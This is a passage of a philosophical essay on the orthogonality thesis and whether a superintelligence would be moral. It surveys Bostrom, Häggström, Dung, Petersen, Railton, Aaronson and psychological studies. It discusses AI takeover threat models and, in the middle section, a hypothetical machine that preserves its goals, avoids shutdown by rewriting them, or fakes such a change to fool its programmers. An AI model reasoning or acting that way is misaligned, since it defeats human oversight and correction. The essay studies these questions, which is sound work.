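Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that we can. He rejects the idea that it might revise its goals and then fail to act on them, because in this debate a system's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. It would think about its instrumental goals all the time, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. It might sometimes think about its final goals too, though how often is an open question and may depend on its design. He thinks that when it did, it would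 nearly always leave them unchanged.

He has two answers to the puzzle about AlphaGo+++. Calling a thought "accessible" to a machine may mean that the machine can consider it or that the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider everything on the list, but it would believe only what was true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same.

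This answer depends on an odd reading of "utility", since someone who worries about killing all humans is not worrying about Go. Häggström's other answer is better because it allows for the ordinary meaning. Suppose the machine correctly concludes that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure relative to its suffering. Its goal still concerns only Go, so it has no reason to act on that conclusion.

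The same disagreement came up when Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers online. Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to mean that a Go machine could not even consider whether a world of pleasure is better than a world of pain. Readers replied that the thesis sets no such limit, and that a machine can consider a statement, or even believe it, without being motivated by it. One reader imagined a person trapped in a simulation who must win a game of Go to save everyone she loves from endless torture. The simulated people around her feel nothing, and she would happily bribe or delete them to win. If someone told her that winning by superior play is more honourable, she would understand but not care.

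Other readers pointed to AIXI, the idealised reward-collector in Armstrong's argument, as a superintelligent agent whose goal never changes. AIXI is a poor counterexample because it cannot reason about its goal. The authors had meant that superintelligent AI would *definitely* escape control, and they conceded that an argument that it "could" escape might have a different structure. They also admitted that they had no theory of how goals are related or of how anyone judges one goal to be better than another. Without such a theory, it is hard to explain why reflection should lead a machine to abandon the goal of making paperclips.

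### Able to change its goal, with no reason to

A superintelligence might keep a goal it could change because changing it would mean getting less of what it wants now. The paperclip machine had the same reason for not coming to care about people. Bostrom used the term "goal-content integrity" for the instrumental goal of keeping one's final goals as they are. This applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely drop instrumental goals as it learns more.

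Häggström describes a paperclip machine that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it switches. It may understand every argument for preserving ecosystems. But it needs a standard to choose between the two goals, and its only standard when it chooses is the number of paperclips, so it keeps its current goal.

Dung makes this point against Müller and Cannon. He accepts, for the reasons they give, that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but says it might have no motive to change it. On his account, the orthogonality thesis requires that a superintelligence might not *want* to revise its final goals, and evidence that it could revise them does not count against that. The disagreement then depends on whether anything other than its existing goals can motivate a machine. Dung's reply fails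 if moral insight can do this by itself.

Even a machine that cares only about its present goals will sometimes change them. Bostrom listed four kinds of situation in which an agent might do so deliberately:

- Other agents can see its goals, and it would get better deals if, for example, it really wanted to keep its promises.
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, which it may want to satisfy or frustrate.
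- One of its final goals is about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.
- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory or processing power and will hardly ever affect a decision.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the cases that involve other agents. In its opening story, a paperclip machine of about human ability realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later makes its code easier to read so they can see that the change is real.

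Some invented numbers show when this makes sense. Suppose the machine would make 1,000 paperclips if it survived with its old goal, but has only a 10% chance of surviving. Keeping that goal yields 100 expected paperclips. If the new goal guarantees survival and still yields 600 paperclips, the machine should switch. Now suppose it is powerful enough that the programmers have only a 5% chance of stopping it. Keeping the old goal now yields 950 expected paperclips, which is more than 600, so the machine no longer has a reason to switch.

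Miller and colleagues set three conditions for most such changes. The machine must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see its goal, at least in part. The machine gains nothing by changing its goal if others can't see it, and would do better to fake the change if it can fool them.

The paper treats these cases as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, because how a machine rewrites its goal would depend partly on how intelligent it is. It distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in *every* environment, from a weak version, in which each combination is possible in *some* environment. The examples count only against the strong version. In the paper's view, the thesis applies in full to a machine that is by far the most powerful agent, while a machine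 with a few powerful peers would change its goals somewhat, and one competing for survival with many equally matched machines would give up almost everything it originally wanted in order to influence the others.

This is little help to Müller and Cannon. Their singularity claim describes an AI that people cannot control, which leaves people little to bargain with. The competitive case isn't reassuring either, since machines whose goals have become almost entirely about survival need not value people. In the opening story, however, the programmers are safe because the machine's goal really changed while it was still weak. By the time it could turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer had that goal. An early change of goal can therefore protect people later, provided they can check that the change is genuine.

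### People who change their goals

People often revise their goals without doing any such calculation, so a machine that resists changes to its goals seems unlike anything we know. Bostrom thought that people often do this because they don't know exactly what their final goals are. He also accepted that people sometimes knowingly change their final goals. For example, a woman who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, predicting that she will come to love the child for its own sake. He suggested that she may already want to become someone who cares in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent, and that the new goal would then serve an old one. This explanation fits some parents, but probably not all.

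Dung offers two explanations of the apparent difference between people and machines. The first is that our true final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and people don't reason themselves out of wanting to breathe. The second is that the difference may be real, because training may fix a machine's final goals by a process separate from its reasoning, whereas reasoning may help to shape people's final goals.

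The comparison with breathing makes the claim harder to refute by making it trivial. If a woman gives up a career in banking to become a nun, we can always say that banking was never her *final* goal. Similarly, when the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind in this way would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and must have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He admits that there is "a bit of circularity" here, because the answer assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. If "final" just means "whatever never changes on reflection", then by definition reflection can't change final goals, but we still don't know whether the AI systems people build will have any.

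Dung's suggestion that people and machines differ is more promising, because evidence could support it. But the argument would then depend on how developers train their systems. A machine with one explicit utility function would have a clear standard for rejecting any other goal. A system that learned from human writing might have many half-formed and conflicting aims, as people do, and might revise some of them in light of others.

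In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig challenges the view that an AI's final goal is fixed. He argues that this view depends on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. This might happen, for example, if an AI had trouble fitting the vague notion of a paperclip to its improving picture of physics. In an earlier version of the argument, Totschnig (2019) claimed only that a fully autonomous machine is possible in general, not that anyone could build one yet.

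*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that giving up a goal is irrational. A rational agent should take the means to the goals it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it doesn't break this rule. If I stop wanting to learn Greek and throw away my grammar book, I'm not neglecting a goal I still have. This seems right about what rationality demands. But the paperclip machine can foresee, while it still has its goal, that changing the goal would mean 990 fewer paperclips. If it chooses by counting paperclips, it will refuse the change, whether or not accepting would have been irrational.

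*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to an earlier step in the argument, the separation between intelligence and values. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that the two are wholly separate. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but applying it to a machine trained on tasks its developers chose would take a further argument. It also shows at most that intelligence comes with *some* values, which may be as different from ours as a tiger's are.

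Goals that can change are therefore not necessarily safer than fixed ones. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's goals changing over time until they settle. If they can settle almost anywhere, the orthogonality thesis is right. If they always settle on the one true morality, the optimists are right, at least if that morality favours keeping us alive. Or there might be a limited number of stopping points, some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goals, but could still try to start it on a path towards a good stopping point.

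### The argument without the word

Since the complaint is about a word, one can test it by leaving the word out:

1. People may build a system that is able to outmanoeuvre them.
2. That system may pursue a goal they do not share.
3. In pursuing the goal, it may do them enormous harm, and they may be unable to stop it.

No term changes its meaning here, so the charge of equivocation doesn't apply. The system doesn't have to be a superintelligence either. Dung notes in passing that an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior in only some strategically important areas. Müller and Cannon partly concede this in what they say about instrumental AI, but they would say that outmanoeuvring all of humanity requires a wide view of the world, which would also let the system question its goal.

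Many people outmanoeuvre others while pursuing goals that those others do not share. A good swindler understands his victims' hopes in detail and can reflect on his own life as well as anyone. He may have doubts about his career and carry on. His general intelligence doesn't make him honest, so Müller and Cannon would need to explain why a machine that is better than he is at outmanoeuvring people could not also pursue goals they do not share.

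They could make the weaker claim that it becomes less likely. To outmanoeuvre people in many different situations, a system must think about many things, including what people value and why, and any of these might lead it to reconsider what it is doing. This part of their objection still applies after the rewording. It is a claim about what usually happens, so neither the definition of intelligence nor the orthogonality thesis can settle it.

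The rewording also shows how much defenders still have to prove. Grace begins her outline of the case with the claim that superhuman systems would be goal-directed, and gives separate reasons for it. Someone who starts from "intelligence" in Bostrom's sense can easily skip this step, because skill at choosing means to an end already suggests that there is an end. Defenders must also support the step from an unshared goal to enormous harm. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to do so.

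## The view that a superintelligence would be moral

Müller and Cannon thought that a machine able to reflect on its goals might give up a bad one, but they admitted they had no theory of how anyone judges one goal to be better than another. Other philosophers have long had such theories, and one of the oldest lies behind Socrates' claim that nobody does wrong knowingly.

Socrates reasoned that everyone wants what is good for them, and that doing wrong harms the wrongdoer more than the victim. A man who cheats his neighbour has therefore misjudged his own interests, so a mind that knew enough would not make this mistake. But a paperclip machine doesn't have to want what is good for it, and it may not even be the sort of thing that can be well or badly off.

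Kant held that morality is a demand of reason that applies to every rational being, whatever it wants. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, and he wouldn't get his loan. Kant thought the man was acting on a rule that he could not consistently want everyone to follow, which made the act contrary to reason as well as wrong. If greater intelligence makes a machine more rational in Kant's sense, it also makes the machine more moral. But Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, whereas the orthogonality thesis is only about intelligence.

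Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) presents this as a dispute between followers of Hume, who think desires are beyond rational criticism, and followers of Kant, who expect the desires of rational beings to converge eventually. A reader objected in the comments that Kant's principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end, and that Kant saw the most moral worth in doing right despite wanting to do wrong. If the reader is correct, a Kantian paperclip machine could always want paperclips but refuse to kill anyone for them, which would be enough for us.

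In 1978 the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to turn the Kantian idea into something like a proof. He argued that any agent that acts for a purpose must think the purpose worth achieving. It can't act without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary and hold that others ought not to take them away. Its only ground for this claim is that it has purposes. Other agents have purposes too, so to be consistent it must accept that they have the same claim on it. By this argument, a paperclip-making AI that claimed a right to keep running would have to grant people the same right.

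The most questionable step is from "I need this" to "others ought to let me have it". A chess player wants to keep her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent does anything wrong by taking it. The machine could want to keep running in the same way, and take precautions, without claiming a right to, so it could not be accused of inconsistency.

Kornai, whom Armstrong had cited as taking this kind of argument seriously, wanted to build on it. He argued that no physical safety mechanism could restrain an advanced AI, so any guarantee would have to be mathematical. He proposed a research programme that he thought could guarantee that AI poses no threat to our existence, but he made no promises about what good AI might do. In *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori later proposed building on Gewirth's ethics with partly logic-based programs that prove theorems inside a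 closed test environment. They worried that an AI's alignment with human values might fade as AI systems evolve. An ethics that followed from reason alone presumably wouldn't fade, but the guarantee can be no stronger than Gewirth's argument.

### From moral facts to a moral machine

A more common argument in the recent debate treats morality as something a superintelligence would discover, as it would discover new physics. Häggström, who later defended the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon, examined this possibility in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), along with three other challenges to the theory. As Dung reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly like this:

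1. There are moral facts.
2. Those facts are knowable, and a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right.

Step 1 is moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If slavery was wrong even in societies where everyone approved of it, there is at least one such fact. Step 3 is moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. A friend might say that eating meat is seriously wrong and then order a steak without any reluctance. An internalist would say she can't have meant it, while an externalist would say she may have meant it and just not care.

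There is a good case for step 2. A superintelligence would need to know a great deal of mathematics, and no instrument can detect a mathematical fact. If it can learn facts like these, it is hard to see why it couldn't learn moral facts too. Being able to imagine a mind that is brilliant about everything except ethics doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like that. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but we wouldn't expect the best biologist in history to do so. Evolution gave people general powers of reasoning, not a special ability to do moral philosophy, and we have used those powers on questions that had nothing to do with our survival.

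But a machine might learn mathematics more reliably than ethics. If it gets its calculus wrong, its bridges fall down, so it has a reason to find the error. Wrongly believing that it is acceptable to drown a village wouldn't make its dams fail. It would still have to learn what people *believe* about drowning villages, because they would try to stop it. However, people could be mistaken about other moral questions, and the machine would lose nothing by sharing their mistakes.

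This makes more plausible Bostrom's suggestion that an excellent planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. He didn't say what the faculty might be, but one candidate is the ability to feel pain. If nobody can fully understand why suffering is bad without having suffered, a machine that feels nothing could read everything ever written about suffering and still not fully understand why it is bad. Bostrom also noted that an agent could be superintelligent without reasoning equally well about means and ends in every domain, so an agent that lacked this faculty could still be superintelligent.

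Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral claims, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On the question about moral motivation, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism.

The share of surveyed philosophers who accept both step 1 and step 3 is probably below 27%, the figure obtained by multiplying 65.35% by 41.18%. That calculation assumes that a philosopher's opinion on one question has no bearing on her opinion on the other, but Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists. If moral facts are simply there, like the facts of geology, it is puzzling that merely learning one should move anybody. Someone who thinks that moral judgements express our attitudes will find it much less puzzling that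 they motivate us. The two percentages alone show only that the share lies between 6.53% and 41.18%. The survey didn't ask whether moral facts are knowable, and even a precise count of philosophers would not show how likely they are to be right.

The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives a looser version of the argument. It argues that more intelligent agents tend to have truer beliefs, including moral beliefs if there are moral truths, and that believing something is wrong is a good reason not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, though other motives could outweigh their moral ones. It grants that a paperclip machine is possible.

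Tendencies can weaken when linked like this. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 with good goals, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If intelligence affects goals only through moral beliefs, its correlation with good goals is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If intelligence is also connected to goals in other ways, perhaps by making an agent better at finding excuses, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. One reader of the essay accepted that moral realism was vaguely good news but thought it made only a marginal difference.

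### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Internalism comes in several strengths, and many philosophers accept only a weak one. On a conditional version, judging an act to be right motivates anyone who is psychologically normal, or anyone who is practically rational. A paperclip machine is not psychologically normal, so the rule might not apply to it. Many internalists also think that other motives can outweigh this motivation. Dung points out that the argument fails on these weaker versions, but he grants the strong version, which has no exceptions, to make his own task harder.

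He then considers amoralists. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but feels no pull towards doing what she says they ought to do. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do these things. She may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call right, or she may not have fully grasped the concept. Either way, the defect has nothing to do with how intelligent she is.

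Strong internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". It limits what counts as a moral judgement, but not what the machine can do. Similarly, it is necessarily true that no bachelor is married, but a bachelor can still marry, and he then stops being a bachelor.

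A defender could reply that Dung's machine does not know the moral facts, because knowing them requires sincere judgement, whereas the superintelligence in step 2 does know them. But this stronger internalism in step 3 makes step 2 much harder to believe. A superintelligence would plausibly work out the correct answers to moral questions, because it is good at working things out. To count as knowing those answers, though, it must now also be moved by them, and skill at working things out doesn't obviously provide that motivation.

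Step 1 may well be true, and Dung's reply doesn't depend on denying it. Step 2 is believable if it means that a superintelligence would give excellent answers to moral questions. Step 3 is believable too, at least as a claim about what to call a sincere moral judgement. On these readings, though, a machine could satisfy both steps and still be an amoralist, so step 4 doesn't follow.

Even if it did follow, "some motivation" might be very little. In the factory example, a planner that gave harm a weight of 0.4 still chose the harmful plan. But a tiny amount of concern was enough to get the spillway built, because it cost almost nothing. If the argument did work, a superintelligence would at least avoid harms when doing so barely set back its other goals.

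### Whether learning about the world takes some ethics

A defender might still hope that a machine which didn't respond to moral reasons would be worse at learning in general. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that there may be a "root connection" between becoming responsive to evidence and becoming responsive to moral considerations, so that removing one would seriously impair the other. If engineers instead added moral sensitivity to a finished intelligence, he observes, they could presumably remove it without making the machine any less clever.

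Much of his evidence comes from small children. A baby can't check whether her eyes and ears are reliable before she uses them, so she has to trust them at first and let experience correct her. She has to trust the people around her in the same way, because if she waited for proof that they were trustworthy, she would never get the experience she needed to find out. In their second year, children try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. By the age of three or four, they will resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, so they are not merely learning to obey.

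Railton thinks this willingness to cooperate is part of what makes people so intelligent. On their own, two-year-old children are reportedly about as good at solving problems as chimpanzees of the same age. But two-year-olds can work on a task together, take different roles and divide the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees do not do spontaneously. Language, on which most later learning depends, survives only because enough people use it honestly and helpfully. He therefore counts the ability to form cooperative relationships as a basic faculty of learning, like perception or memory.

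Railton also thinks that adults use their general understanding of people when they make moral judgements. In his lectures at Michigan, he polled students about runaway trolleys. In one case, the only way to save five workers is to beckon to a man across the track, so that he steps in front of the trolley and dies. Between 60% and 70% of students said you should not beckon. In another, you wave five workers off the track, and a bystander who sees you wave steps onto it and dies. Between 70% and 90% said you should wave. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but most said that waving would make no difference. Railton thinks they imagined what kind of person would do each thing. The polls fit his view but do little to prove it, and he admits that they were not controlled experiments.

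One objection is that some people are both clever and ruthless. Railton replies that psychopaths are less capable than their popular image suggests. They tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He concedes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities may be quite intelligent and can do well for a long time by exploiting others. But he points out that they exploit a community that more cooperative people built, and that no known human society consists mainly of people who behave this way.

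This is less reassuring about an AI than about a society. The first superintelligence could learn from the textbooks and libraries that cooperative people had already produced, even if it could not sustain a cooperative community itself, just as the Machiavellian does.

Railton's definition of moral sensitivity also covers both moral competence and moral motivation, but his evidence is much better for competence. A child who wants to predict her parents has to learn what they want, much as the dam-building machine had to learn what the councillors thought was fair. But he writes that a machine could simulate other people's experiences in the relevant way if it both models their inner states well and "can accord intrinsic weight to others' imputed goals". That weight is like w in the factory example, which can be zero however good the model is.

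Railton hopes that superintelligent machines will see that people are worth more to them as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines have grown up socially among us. They might, but only while people really are worth more to them as partners. Fox objected to the optimists that kindness is advantageous only among rough equals, and that objection applies here too. Machines could also learn a great deal by cooperating with one another and leaving us out. Railton himself mentions that as babies become more socially aware, they also start to favour people they see as members of their own group.

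Dung says that Railton's conclusion conflicts with the spirit of the orthogonality thesis but not with its wording, since even a strong connection between intelligence and morality would leave immoral superintelligences possible. He thinks a real refutation would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities, and he denies that Railton attempts this. That seems a little unfair. If creatures need some willingness to cooperate for its own sake to learn as much as we do, then an ability does depend on something very like a goal.

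Dung's evidence is that reinforcement learning works for almost any reward. Video-game programs sometimes find a way to collect points without playing properly, for example by going round in circles indefinitely, and become superhumanly good at something nobody wanted them to do. This shows that considerable skill doesn't require a sensible goal, let alone a moral one. But a program can master a video game alone, and Railton is interested in the open-ended abilities that people acquire together. The evidence also may not apply to systems that learn in other ways. For instance, some philosophers doubt that a system has any goals at all if it has only learned to reproduce the correct answers to training examples.

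### A machine that has to work out its own goal

In Dung's picture, a machine gets its final goal from its reward function. The philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that anyone could give a machine a complicated goal this way. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argues, largely from premises that Bostrom accepts, that a superintelligence would have to work out for itself what its final goal was and would probably end up reasoning ethically in the process.

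Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, or paperclips only 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap on first use. It is also unclear whether a paperclip counts if it could never hold paper because the machine has already turned all the paper and people into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less of a threat. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but Petersen thinks they would always leave others for the machine to settle.

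It is unclear how a machine could learn a *final* goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, it must be applying some deeper standard, so the old goal was never really final, as in Häggström's reply about ecosystems. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. His proposed solution is coherence, the standard that the machine's aims and beliefs should fit together, which he considers too formal to be a goal. A machine that tries to be coherent can't both require and forbid paperclips under 20 nanometres, and it can't plan to make paperclips from a material it believes doesn't exist. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, we think he has changed his values and is better for it.

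Some followers of Kant think that coherence is enough to make an agent moral. Petersen doesn't rely on this, because the philosopher Allan Gibbard described what seems to be a counterexample, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So Petersen adds some beliefs that a software mind would probably have. It could copy itself and rewrite its own code, so it would see no sharp line between its future self and another program that carried on its work. It would also see no sharp line between itself and its designers, who directed it towards their goals just as it directs its successors towards its own. Those designers presumably wanted paperclips they could use.

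Even if the designer were a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss, she would have taken many of her aims from other people, and the machine would have no natural place to stop tracing those aims back. It would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

Petersen moves too quickly from understanding the designers to sharing their goals. A woman may know that her parents raised her to be a doctor, understand exactly why, and still become a sculptor. The machine could likewise know why people wanted paperclips and treat this only as a fact about people. The lack of sharp lines between minds also doesn't determine whose goals the machine should include. Petersen borrowed from Bostrom the idea of grouping software agents by their values instead of by their bodies or memories. But the agents in such a group could easily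 all want paperclips, and most people would not belong to it.

Petersen has a stronger point about Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so to get what she wants now, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Contrary to what Bostrom thought, this preference does make her less competent, because it is hard to reach your goals when you have to fight yourself every week. But the paperclip machine doesn't have this problem, because its goal is the same every day.

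Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He pointed out that his claims may each be plausible but are much less likely to all be true. For example, six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also allowed an exception for simple goals. Engineers might manage to specify an exact kind of paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and the goal of making as many as possible might be enough to get a superintelligence started. In that case, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble".

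### If the machine found the true morality

These arguments are all meant to show that a superintelligence would be moral. But as Pearce pointed out, a moral mind need not favour humans. Whether it would look after us depends on what the true morality requires.

Suppose the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the available one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering. Human bodies are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. If the matter and energy that keep one person fairly content could keep a thousand simple minds in ecstasy, a machine that followed this morality perfectly would replace us. It would do so without malice or indifference, because it would count our suffering in full, but the simple minds' pleasure would outweigh it.

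Few people believe this would be right, and our strong conviction that it would be wrong is some evidence against the theory. But anyone who relies on a machine to discover moral facts must accept that we may be wrong about them. One reader of *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggested that if our present moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look nearly arbitrary to us.

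Dung accepts that a moral superintelligence might cause our extinction if our extinction were morally good, but he says we probably ought not to resist in that case. This is less clear than he suggests. Many people think you may defend your own life even when your death would be better for the world overall. If they are right, people could be justified in fighting a machine that was also justified in attacking them.

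A work published by Oxford University Press describes another way this could happen. Whatever a rational agent wants, it will want to understand the world, and a superintelligence that truly understood the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up its old goals to serve it. We might be "simply irrelevant" to that God, though we tend to imagine one who cares for us. Even an AI designed to be friendly could then reluctantly set us aside for something that mattered more.

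This could even make it dangerous to try to build a friendly machine. To look after us reliably, the machine would need to understand from the inside what it is like to hope and to suffer. The essay argues that only a rational agent could do this, and on Kant's view the values of rational agents converge. Such a machine might therefore discover that people don't matter, which a cruder machine might never do. But a machine that wanted only paperclips could be dangerous without discovering this.

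## Whether more intelligent people and models behave better

Myers and Everett's participants expected a smarter machine to care more about people. Nobody can yet test this on a superintelligence, but intelligence already varies among people and among language models, the systems behind chatbots. If more intelligent people and more capable models reliably behaved better, that would be some evidence for the optimists, although a paperclip machine would still be possible.

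Scott Aaronson thinks the human record is encouraging. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a March 2023 blog post written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, he rejected the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and accepted at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". An angle of exactly 90 degrees would mean that intelligence and goals are unrelated, and Aaronson thinks the angle is somewhat smaller. He granted that some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin, but he thought it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much.

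Aaronson's main evidence is education. He argued that it has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, by widening their empathy and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He acknowledged exceptions, and thought the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who built Pakistan's nuclear programme, had never learned how to make the weapons. But he thought a paperclip machine would be a very strange exception, because it would master moral philosophy in order to deceive us and never use it to question its own goal. He accepted that this was possible but denied that it was "trivial".

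Education is different from intelligence. Schools deliberately teach children how to treat each other, as well as subjects like arithmetic. If educated people have better goals, one reason may be that their teachers chose those goals and taught them, just as Nazi schools taught other goals. Aaronson's history therefore supports the idea that a good upbringing makes people better. The equivalent for a machine would be good training, and people who warn about AI already agree that training matters.

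Aaronson also considered the academics who supported Hitler. He thought most of them were second-raters who resented better colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, who found Nazism contemptible. He named the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions. He said the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the literary theorist Paul de Man were just the sort of "philosophers" he would have expected to become Nazis. That dismisses Heidegger as a counterexample a little too easily, since many philosophers consider him one of the most important thinkers of his century. Aaronson's list of exceptions also omits Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics and campaigned for the Nazis against "Jewish physics".

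He went on to call the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis, and said the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. But many of the scientists he listed on the Allied side had fled governments that would have dismissed or killed them, so their choice of side is weak evidence of how intelligence affects goals. And even if decent societies attract clever people, it doesn't follow that being clever makes people decent.

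Aaronson has since become more worried. In a post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as others and that the least he could do was "update". The post also announced a debate with Soares about the orthogonality thesis.

### Crime, dark traits and cooperation

Criminologists have long found that people with lower IQ scores have more criminal convictions on average. Optimists cite this finding most often, but it is hard to interpret. Convictions count only people who were caught, and more intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding that. Low scores are also associated with poverty and failure at school, which may themselves lead to crime. And someone with a good salary has more to lose by stealing a car, so he might not steal it even if he doesn't care about its owner.

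Personality traits are closer to moral motivation. Psychopathy, for example, involves a lack of remorse and concern for others. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined earlier studies of how intelligence relates to psychopathy and similar disorders. The published version's abstract describes the association as "small".

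*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) examined psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to coolly manipulate people for one's own ends), which psychologists call the Dark Triad. The paper's highlights describe the relationship between these traits and general mental ability as "nearly zero". Longwood University, where one of the researchers worked, quotes the paper's conclusion that people with these traits are "neither brute dullards nor evil geniuses on average".

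According to the website Clearer Thinking, the correlations between IQ and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in O'Boyle's analysis and from −0.06 to 0.08 in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a 2022 analysis by Michels that identified 143 studies. Even a correlation of 0.08 means intelligence accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a trait. In its own sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking found stronger correlations for narcissism (−0.20) and sadism (−0.24), but not for Machiavellianism (−0.02).

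Statisticians can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so these numbers give a rough value for Aaronson's angle. The figure for sadism implies an angle of about 76 degrees between being intelligent and not being sadistic. O'Boyle's figures imply angles between about 87 and 92 degrees for the absence of the dark traits. "Pretty large" therefore understates the angle for most of these traits. The result for Machiavellianism matters most, because a coldly manipulative person is the nearest human equivalent to a capable and indifferent machine.

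Intelligence has a much clearer effect on cooperation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in a trait such as intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had them play games in which the same players met repeatedly. Intelligence had a "large and positive long-run effect" on cooperation. The effect was strong in games where cheating brought a short-run gain but a long-run loss.

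A purely selfish player would also cooperate in such games if she could work out the expected payoffs. Suppose two players each earn £3 per round if both cooperate and £1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets £5. After every round there is a 75% chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. If the other player cooperates until he is cheated and then cheats for the rest of the game, she can expect 4 × £3, or £12, by always cooperating. If she always cheats, she can expect £5 in the first round and £1 in each of an average of three more, or £8. Working this out takes instrumental intelligence but doesn't require caring about the other player.

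If the other player can't retaliate and has to go on cooperating, cheating in every round is now worth 4 × £5, or £20, and the same selfish calculation favours cheating. This illustrates Fox's point about kindness among rough equals. A more intelligent player will see sooner when cooperation is in their interest, and also when it no longer is.

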